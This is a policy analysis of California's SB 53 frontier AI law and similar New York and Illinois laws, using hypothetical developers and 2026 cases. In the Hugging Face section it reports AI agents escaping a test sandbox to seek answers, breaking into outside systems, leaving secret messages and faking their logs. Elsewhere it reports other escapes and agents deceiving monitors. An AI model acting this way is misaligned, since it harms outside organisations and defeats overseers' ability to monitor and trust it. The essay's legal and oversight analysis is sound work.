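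The first team finds that Alder's new model raises the success rate by 4 points. The second team needs another three weeks, but a competitor is about to launch a product, so Alder releases the model without waiting. The second team later finds a rise of 5 points, which is well within the limit, and nobody has been harmed.

Alder has still violated the act because it failed to comply with its own framework. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Alder's transparency report must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, so an honest report would reveal the breach. If Alder wrote that both teams had finished, the false statement would be a second violation.

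Birch's staff also run a study, and find a rise of 25 points. They discuss the result, decide that training the model to refuse dangerous requests is a proportionate response, and release the model. Birch publishes a truthful summary. It has released a much more dangerous model than Alder did, but it has followed its framework. An employee who objected would find it hard to point to a broken rule.

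The Attorney General could argue that Birch never published a compliant framework. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a promise to use good judgment is hardly a technical protocol. The act also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. Birch would reply that it met the act's requirements by describing its approach to all ten subjects, and would cite the committee's statement that the bill prescribes no particular standards. The state would have a good case against a framework that left out thresholds entirely, but a weaker one against Birch, because a court would have to decide how much detail is enough without guidance from the act.

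Alder could have avoided the violation by changing its framework before the release to require only one team. It would then have had 30 days to publish the change and a justification. The act does not expressly require a company to publish a change before relying on it, though the Attorney General could argue that the old version remains binding until the new one is published. Next year, Alder's lawyers may well suggest a weaker promise, to involve outside teams only "where practicable".

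### SB 1047 and its board

California's previous attempt, SB 1047, would have given the state more to use against Birch. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in 2024, and it covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models within the state government. According to the committee, the board would have issued guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, made regulations updating which models the law covered, and set standards for auditors.

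SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols before they began training, including the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and make reasonable efforts to put safeguards in place, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, which compares the two bills, describes these audits as annual. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz expected the law to rely heavily on public scrutiny of the plans, with court orders available if a situation became dire enough.

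Although Birch had kept the promises in its framework, the state could still have argued that releasing a model with a 25-point rise and so few safeguards was unreasonable. But "unreasonable" is an open-ended standard, and a developer would have wanted to know in advance how a court would apply it. The essay *More on SB 53* describes SB 1047's rules on conduct as vague and impossible to comply with. The board's guidance could have reduced that problem over time, as Ottawa hoped its regulations would.

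Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which the committee reproduces, he argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, and he wanted evidence-based rules that could keep pace with the technology.

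SB 53 only partly addresses those objections. It still applies only to models above 10^26 operations, and it reserves the heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. The trade associations pointed this out, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. The act addresses the complaint about strict standards much better because it sets almost no such standards.

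### What the legislature cut from SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May, before it contained its main duties. In July, Wiener expanded it into a transparency bill based on the recommendations of the working group Newsom had set up after the veto, according to the senator's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that Wiener said the new version moved away from liability and made companies' voluntary safety commitments legally enforceable.

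The Assembly committee approved that version in mid-July, and legislators then narrowed it. The committee's 11 September analysis lists the cuts and says they were meant to address the opposition's concerns.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 before the cuts | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the law's scope | The board, by regulation | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
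| Independent audits | Yes, to the board's standards | Yes, from 2030 | No |
| Financial threshold | Over $100 million to train the model | $100 million in annual revenue | $500 million in annual revenue, for the heaviest duties |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

The last amendments came on 5 September. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Assembly passed the bill a week later by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 29 to 8. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Despite the concessions, the main trade associations still opposed the bill at the time of the hearing unless it changed further, while Anthropic supported it. The committee warned that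 some groups might not have had time to update their positions since the amendments.

Keeping the Attorney General's power would have let the state respond faster when a smaller or more efficiently trained model became dangerous. It would not have made Birch's framework more specific, because the power concerned only which developers the law covered.

Audits would have helped mainly with companies like Alder. If Alder had concealed that the second team was late, an auditor could have discovered it. An auditor who checked whether Birch had followed its framework would probably have found nothing wrong. The ban on unreasonable risk and the board's guidance could have applied to Birch, but both were lost when SB 1047 was vetoed.

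SB 53 asks the Department of Technology for recommendations only on how to define "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes the task more broadly, as recommending "appropriate updates to the law". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. In preparing them, the department must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders could verify this. The act does not ask anyone to recommend what a good framework should contain.

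### Why trust the developers?

The fullest case for this approach comes from the working group's June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommends that the state "trust but verify". The report argues that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, so policy should draw on that expertise. It also says that methods for testing models are immature and that there are no common standards yet for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. A state agency that wrote detailed tests in 2025 would have had little settled science to base them on.

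They also found that developers published too little for outsiders to judge them. They cite a 2024 index of how much major developers disclosed, in which the average score was 47% for risks and 31% for mitigations. A duty to publish could raise those scores even if companies did not change how they handled risks.

Some leading companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues wanted incentives for companies to follow through on them, particularly where competition might lead them not to. Anthropic made a similar argument in its letter supporting SB 53, warning that without the bill, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because it already did most of what the bill required and its competitors would have to catch up, but that doesn't make the argument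 wrong. Under SB 53 a company can still cut back, but it has to publish and explain the change.

Two think tanks that usually favour light regulation also defend the choice. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* adds that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment and can give legislators the information to write better rules later.

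In the working group's report, however, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is insufficient without independent verification. Their main historical examples are tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and cancer, and oil companies, which modelled global warming accurately while telling the public that the science was uncertain. They also give California's building code as an example of detailed rules working well, since it limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches and builders still put up houses. That code developed through long trial and error, which is a reason to expect detailed AI rules to develop over time rather than all be written in 2025.

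SB 53 includes most of the trust the report called for but only some of the verification. The state receives incident reports and confidential summaries, and it can punish false statements, but it has no auditors or inspectors to check whether a company's tests were any good. In the governor's announcement, the working group's three leaders gave the act a careful endorsement, writing that it "moves us towards" their principles.

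### The reward for vague promises

The main objection to the act comes from *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group calls the act a good first step but argues that it does not prevent a company from writing that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company that makes a serious promise can drop it by publishing a new policy. The act also does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use.

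The first claim may be slightly overstated, since a document without protocols might not meet the definition of a framework. The other two follow from the text. A company has to act on a dangerous discovery only if its own framework, or some other law, requires it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the act with ten principles for governing AI and reaches a similar conclusion, calling the act "foundational but limited" and finding only partial or vague alignment with the principles.

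Publicity could discourage vagueness to some extent. Journalists, business customers and prospective employees can compare Birch's framework with Alder's and ask why only one has numbers. Lawfare notes that the act also compels disclosure from companies that had published little, such as xAI. But companies willing to look careless can put up with the criticism, and they are the ones that most need a binding rule.

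Lawsuits are a second possible deterrent. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so victims could still sue Birch for negligence. Bommasani and colleagues expect that, where companies have to publish their safety practices, those with suspect practices would be the most exposed to litigation. Birch's published decision to release the model after a 25-point rise would be useful evidence. But a negligence suit would normally begin only after someone had been hurt, and a biological attack could kill far more people than any company could compensate.

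Requiring a minimum level of detail would give developers less reason to be vague, without making the state choose a safety level. For instance, the legislature could have required each framework to name, for every listed danger, at least one test and the result that would stop a release. Birch could still have set a limit of 40 points, but it would have had to defend that number in public and keep to it.

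More than a year after the signing, California still hasn't settled how detailed frameworks should be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that shares several authors with the 2025 report, lists this among the choices the state faces as it puts the act into practice. It describes the act as a critical first step and recommends that the state strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it hears about serious incidents. The state can encourage companies to write more specific frameworks, but to force one to do so under the current act, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the company's framework was too vague to comply.

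## The first year under California's law

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Within weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during a test. A state official said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. In November the Attorney General sued OpenAI under older, more general laws.

### Legal promises and voluntary ones

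Many developers had published safety policies before California required them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. It compares elements such as capability thresholds, the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need new safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI kept their existing policies and wrote separate documents for the law. Shortly before the act took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and said that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, almost five months after the act took effect. This document is the company's official framework under SB 53 and also its public summary for the EU code. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains in place and covers practices that go beyond the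 law.

This split affects which promises California can enforce. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its frontier AI framework. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the Attorney General would first have to show that the policy was part of the framework. The ban on misleading statements would still apply, because it covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document. But proving that a promise was misleading when the company made it is harder than proving that the company later broke it.

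Anthropic argued that the act "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later", referring to transparency practices such as publishing safety tests. It is largely right about those practices, but a safety promise that a company makes only in a voluntary policy has much less protection.

xAI dated its framework 30 December 2025, two days before the act took effect. In it, xAI (2025) declared that the document complied with SB 53 and that the company would "continuously review and adjust" it.

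### OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons

OpenAI's framework has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, though the upper two describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI argues that nobody can fully study nuclear risk without access to classified information.

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives little more help than a search engine, or gives experts minor help |
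| 2 | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| 3 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or uses laboratory tools to make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |

For the second tier, OpenAI compares the model's help with what people could get from the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. This baseline is sensible because a new model that gives the same help as rival chatbots will not seem harmless for that reason alone.

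OpenAI does not define "meaningful" help with a number. If an uplift study found that the model raised novices' success rate from 30% to 45%, a reader could not tell from the framework whether the model had reached tier 2. The company sets the relevant test scores in advance but does not include them in the framework. Its staff then make a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, which is a useful precaution when a study is small.

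OpenAI is much vaguer about what happens after a model crosses the threshold. If the model's remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels, OpenAI promises not to deploy it without safeguards that reduce the risk enough. It does not define an acceptable level or tie any particular safeguard to tier 2 or tier 3. It says it "may" ask outside experts for their views. The tiers are more specific than anything in the hypothetical Birch's framework, but the promise about safeguards is close to Birch's promise to do whatever is proportionate.

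The other developers divide up the dangers differently. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* bases its thresholds on catastrophic outcomes in three areas (cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control). In the version dated 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) groups model behaviours by how easily people can abuse the model, whether it has worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and what dangerous abilities it has. Anthropic uses capability tiers, as OpenAI does, and also covers sabotage by AI.

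These differences make it hard to tell which company is stricter. Training a model to refuse questions about pathogens should lower its potential for abuse under xAI's scheme, even if the model knows as much as before. The same training would not move a model to a lower tier under OpenAI's scheme, since the tiers describe the model's capabilities. SB 53 does not require developers to use a common measure, so a customer comparing two models' biological risks has to work out how the schemes relate.

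### Changing the promise

OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to its framework. The company presents material changes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". It does not say that either body must approve them. It publishes each material change and the reason for it within 30 days, the longest delay SB 53 allows.

The framework also provides for a yearly review. OpenAI promises to write and carry out a corrective plan if the review finds that it has not followed the EU code, but makes no such promise for breaches of California's law.

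The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, regularly compares the safety practices of nine leading AI companies. In its latest index, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain dangers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so it has reason to judge such changes harshly, but anyone can check whether a promise was removed by comparing the old and new versions.

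Some thresholds still affect what companies do. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. This happened a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny, so it is hard to know how much of the decision to pause was due to the threshold.

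### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The version then in use dated from April 2025.

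That framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Fortune (2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI had announced other measures, including safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities. Restricting access helps stop hackers from using the model, but it does much less to stop a model from misbehaving without being asked.

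OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report released with the model, where it had explained that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work independently for long periods. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model with a "high" cybersecurity rating, whether or not it had that autonomy.

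If a court agreed with the Midas Project, OpenAI's good faith would not be a complete defence. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI could still argue that an honest misreading was a minor violation and deserved a small penalty.

The court would also have to decide whether the safety report explained the framework or changed it. OpenAI could rely on the report if it only explained what the framework already meant. A report that narrowed the promise would look more like a modification of the framework, which the company would have to publish and justify as a modification. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no equivalent rule for frameworks, so a developer can gain from writing unclearly.

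The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published three months later doesn't contain the disputed requirement. It has a separate set of tiers for loss of control, but neither those nor the cybersecurity tiers trigger any specific safeguards. The Midas Project would therefore find it much harder to make the same complaint under the new document. That does not prove that OpenAI wrote it to avoid another complaint, since it also had to satisfy the EU code. The Attorney General might argue that the older promise still counts because OpenAI says the two frameworks "together" describe its practices. OpenAI could answer that it has named only one of them as its framework under SB 53.

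### Was the Hugging Face break-in a critical safety incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets.

The break-in clearly fell outside three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident.

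| Kind of incident | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals model weights, causing death or injury | No. There were no reports of deaths or injuries. |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed dangers, but the known harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but there were no reports of deaths or injuries. |
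| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguably. |

The case for the last kind starts with what the agents did to OpenAI. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that described an independent investigation by the research non-profit METR, the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly clear example of deceiving the people who rely on it.

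The act excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer in order to get around controls. This is narrower than KQED's report that it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, but it had not asked them to leave the test environment or fake their logs. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos escaped from an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to. An escape that a tester asks for fits the exclusion much better, although Mythos then went further than the challenge required.

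The remaining condition is whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could point out that the agents wanted test answers and did limited damage. But a group of agents that can evade its developer and break into an outside company could do far more harm with a different goal or target. The act does not explain how large an increase is "material", so neither answer is obviously wrong.

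California's Office of Emergency Services took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later said that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why this incident did not meet the test for deception. Publishing the Office's reasoning would help other developers, who will have to make the same judgement within 15 days of discovering an incident.

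OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed that it had been hacked. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The public therefore learned of the incident from the two companies, not through SB 53's reporting duty.

According to Mission Local, the act also did not cover cases in which agents from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, or one in which OpenAI agents reportedly hijacked a German website in May. None of these appears to have injured anyone. If legislators had not limited loss-of-control incidents to those that cause death or injury, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in regardless of how much it raised catastrophic risk.

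Wiener believes that SB 1047, his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered the break-in. He was running for Congress when he said so and had an obvious interest in defending the bill. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. That would have given the state a broader basis for questioning OpenAI's test environment, but nobody can know whether the company would have built a better one. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and has since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

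### What California sued over

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. The California Department of Justice was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry complied with California law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that the public shares. News accounts of the complaint do not mention a claim under SB 53.

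The nuisance claim is that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The other main allegation is deception. Bonta argues that OpenAI made promises about safety while its models were cheating on tasks, trying to deceive monitors and attacking other organisations (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

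These general laws give the state an advantage over suing under SB 53, which would require Bonta to connect a misleading statement to catastrophic risk or to OpenAI's compliance with its framework. An unfair competition claim can cover more ordinary promises about security, and the nuisance claim does not require that anyone died. But OpenAI could not have looked up in advance how much isolation or monitoring those laws required. SB 53 was supposed to give developers clearer duties, but the first major case about an AI system escaping its developer's control will depend largely on much older and vaguer ones.

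The civil penalties are small, at $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total would be higher if the court counted each misled customer separately. The more serious threats to OpenAI are probably the request for court orders to change how it works and the demand that it give up any profits from the alleged violations.

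OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and had strengthened its safeguards. The other break-ins support his first point but are less helpful as a defence, because a court could find that several companies ran unsafe tests.

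Bonta could also have tried to show that OpenAI breached its own framework. Less than two months before it announced the break-in, the company wrote that it ran models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default" (limited connections to the outside) and continuously monitored the environments. The agents did have a sandbox, so OpenAI could say it kept the first promise even though the safeguard failed. The monitoring claim would be easier to challenge if the state can prove its allegation that OpenAI failed to monitor the experiments adequately. But the framework does not specify how quickly monitoring should detect an escape, which would make a breach harder to prove.

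### What the state can check

Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in 2025 that SB 53 gave the state no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to depend on the media, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

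The independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much outsiders still depend on a developer's consent. OpenAI limited the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to events from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Their report could cover what the agents did, but not whether managers had ignored earlier warnings. Bonta's subpoena was better suited to that question because OpenAI could not choose its scope. OpenAI has since agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but SB 53 does not require this.

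The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, published six days before the lawsuit, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Governments that act too early may adopt rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The act is meant to make this choice easier by having companies disclose what they know and letting public bodies check it. The law served that aim poorly in July, because the state did not think a report was due on the year's best-known AI incident.

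The report leaves some choices to the state, including how detailed a framework must be. In OpenAI's document, for example, the tiers are detailed enough for an expert to argue about whether a model belongs in tier 2, but the promise about safeguards contains almost nothing an inspector could test. In a non-binding guideline, the state could ask developers to publish the test scores that would change their decisions.

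The state also has to decide how to sort incident reports by urgency. A developer's initial report can be very brief, and officials may have to judge from it whether a model's deception was a minor software problem or a sign of a much larger danger. In the Hugging Face case, a short report might have mentioned the stolen data but left out the faked logs. The Office could ask for further details, but the act, unlike the EU code, sets no deadline for a fuller report.

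Few people have the expertise for this work. One member of the report's writing group, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Another writer has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Much of that automated research would happen inside companies before any public release, a stage for which the state currently relies on confidential summaries from developers.

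California has started to consider stronger checks. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The agencies had until 16 November. On 18 November, the state announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

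Moses also describes two other California laws that could help create a market for audits, though neither requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme in which the government approves independent auditors, with approval criteria due by 1 May 2027. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, a court can consider an audit done under the scheme, but the audit does not settle whether the company is liable. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029.

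The first official reports under SB 53 are due on 1 January 2027. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Office of Emergency Services must report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must report on disclosures from whistleblowers. If the Office keeps to its reading of the act, its report will not count the Hugging Face break-in.

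## New York and Illinois: an agency that can add rules, and audits without audit standards

New York and Illinois copied most of California's SB 53, including its thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. Each state added a check that California lacks. New York created an office that can make rules, and Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois audit requirement starts a year later.

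The table shows the main changes. The New York entries are based on S8828, the amending bill published by the New York State Senate. The Illinois entries are based on a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), and on Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
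|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
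| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

### The ban that New York dropped

New York's legislature passed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). California's vetoed SB 1047 contained a similar ban.

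Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but complained in a memo that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the whole text with one based on California's law.

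Her objection was reasonable. Birch, the hypothetical developer, released its model despite a 25-point rise in novices' success rate. Under the first version, New York could have called that an unreasonable risk, but Birch could not have known in advance how much risk was allowed. The legislature could have kept the ban and told an agency to define "unreasonable". It deleted the ban instead, so Birch can now release the model as long as its own framework allows it. The new text is more specific about documents and deadlines, but it no longer limits how dangerous a released model can be.

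Hochul also promised in her memo that developers would publish frameworks with "standardized criteria", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The legislature likewise called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" in the preamble. But the operative sections contain no criteria. They list the same ten subjects as California's act and leave each developer to choose its own tests and thresholds, so two companies can still measure biological risk in ways that can't be compared. The new office will have to write the criteria if New York is to get standardised disclosures.

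The deal also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the original figures as $10 million and $30 million. Alder, the other hypothetical developer, released a model before its second test team had finished. If it also falsely reported that both teams had finished, the two violations could now cost it up to $4 million in New York, against $2 million in California. At the original rates, the total could have reached $40 million, or 8% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

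### What the office can add by rule

Section 1429, the two-sentence enabling clause, lets the office adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". The office also "may consider" further reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The section's examples include information after a critical safety incident and the transmission of frameworks to the office.

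Davis Wright Tremaine calls the rulemaking authority broad, which is accurate for rules about information. The office could require every framework to name, for each listed danger, at least one test and the result that would stop a release. It could defend this as implementing the act, because section 1421 already requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer sets its thresholds. The office could also require all developers to publish the results of uplift studies in the same format, including the success rates of people with and without the model. That would be a new publication requirement, which the second sentence expressly provides for.

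A rule against releasing any model with a rise of more than 10 points would be much harder to defend. The act requires a developer to assess and manage risk by its own methods, and it sets no limit on risk that such a rule could implement. A developer would also point out that the legislature repealed a ban on unreasonable risk only months before the act took effect. The office can therefore make Birch reveal a great deal about its decision but probably cannot overturn that decision.

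The power over frameworks may turn out to be the most useful, because the office could ask for unredacted copies. Developers already publish their frameworks on their websites, but they may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security. California's act has no clause that entitles the Attorney General to see the unredacted version. New York would first have to settle how to keep these copies confidential, because its act's exemption from the public-records law covers incident reports and assessments of internal use but does not mention frameworks.

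It is unclear how New York would punish a breach of these rules. Its Attorney General, like California's, can seek penalties only for certain breaches. One is failing to publish or send a required document, which would probably include a document required by a new rule. But if a rule required developers to run a particular test, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for skipping it only if the developer had also promised the test in its framework.

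The final act gives the office no express power to enter a company, question staff or test a model, although a Mondaq article predicted that the office would evaluate developers' compliance. The office can review the reports it receives, share them with other agencies, recommend changes to the law and publish an annual report starting in 2028. The Attorney General is responsible for most enforcement.

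### "In detail", and within 72 hours

California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's wording would make it easier to act against Birch. Birch could argue in California that using whatever methods its staff consider suitable is its approach, but in New York it would have to persuade a court that one sentence about suitable methods is a detailed description.

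Birch could comply without becoming any safer. It could write ten pages describing which staff meet, which studies they read and how they vote, and add that they accept any rise below 40 points. The document would at least let the public see and criticise the 40-point limit.

New York also gives developers much less time to report a critical safety incident, only 72 hours. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has. Suppose engineers find altered logs on Monday and by Thursday have good evidence that a model altered them to evade monitoring and that this materially raised catastrophic risk. The report would be due on Sunday, even if the formal investigation took another two weeks. A developer might argue that the "or" lets it wait for the formal finding, but then the words about reasonable belief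 would have no effect.

A reporting deadline applies only if the event counts as a reportable incident. New York copied California's four kinds of incident word for word, including the requirement that a deceptive model demonstrate "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in, which California's Office of Emergency Services did not consider reportable, would therefore raise the same question in New York. New York's office, unlike California's, could settle such questions by rule. It could define "materially", or use its power over further reporting to require notice of every escape from a test environment, whether or not anyone was hurt. Developers would probably object that the second rule rewrote the legislature's definition. The office could answer that the new report was a separate duty and did not make every escape a critical safety incident.

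Developers have slightly less freedom than in California over when they submit confidential summaries of risks from internal use. Both states require these every three months by default, but in New York a developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule. However, New York left out California's whistleblower protections. The Attorney General's office publicised a reporting portal for technology workers in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), but a portal does not stop an employer from dismissing someone who uses it.

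The act has a slightly narrower reach than California's. It exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Since deploying a model includes making it available to others, the act will cover any large developer that sells to New Yorkers.

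### Registration and fees

From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement with the office and pays a share of the office's costs. California has no equivalent.

The statement identifies the company, its New York offices and three people the regulator can contact. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only holders of 50% or more, and many companies will have none. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner.

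None of these items concerns safety, but the office sets the form and can require other information in it. The office also learns from registration which companies it is supposed to supervise. It must publish the list, without the contact details, so a journalist could ask why a company with a very large model is missing.

A developer that fails to file a statement or correct false information faces, after a hearing, a penalty of $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer. A company would be more likely to register because operating without a statement is illegal than because of the fine.

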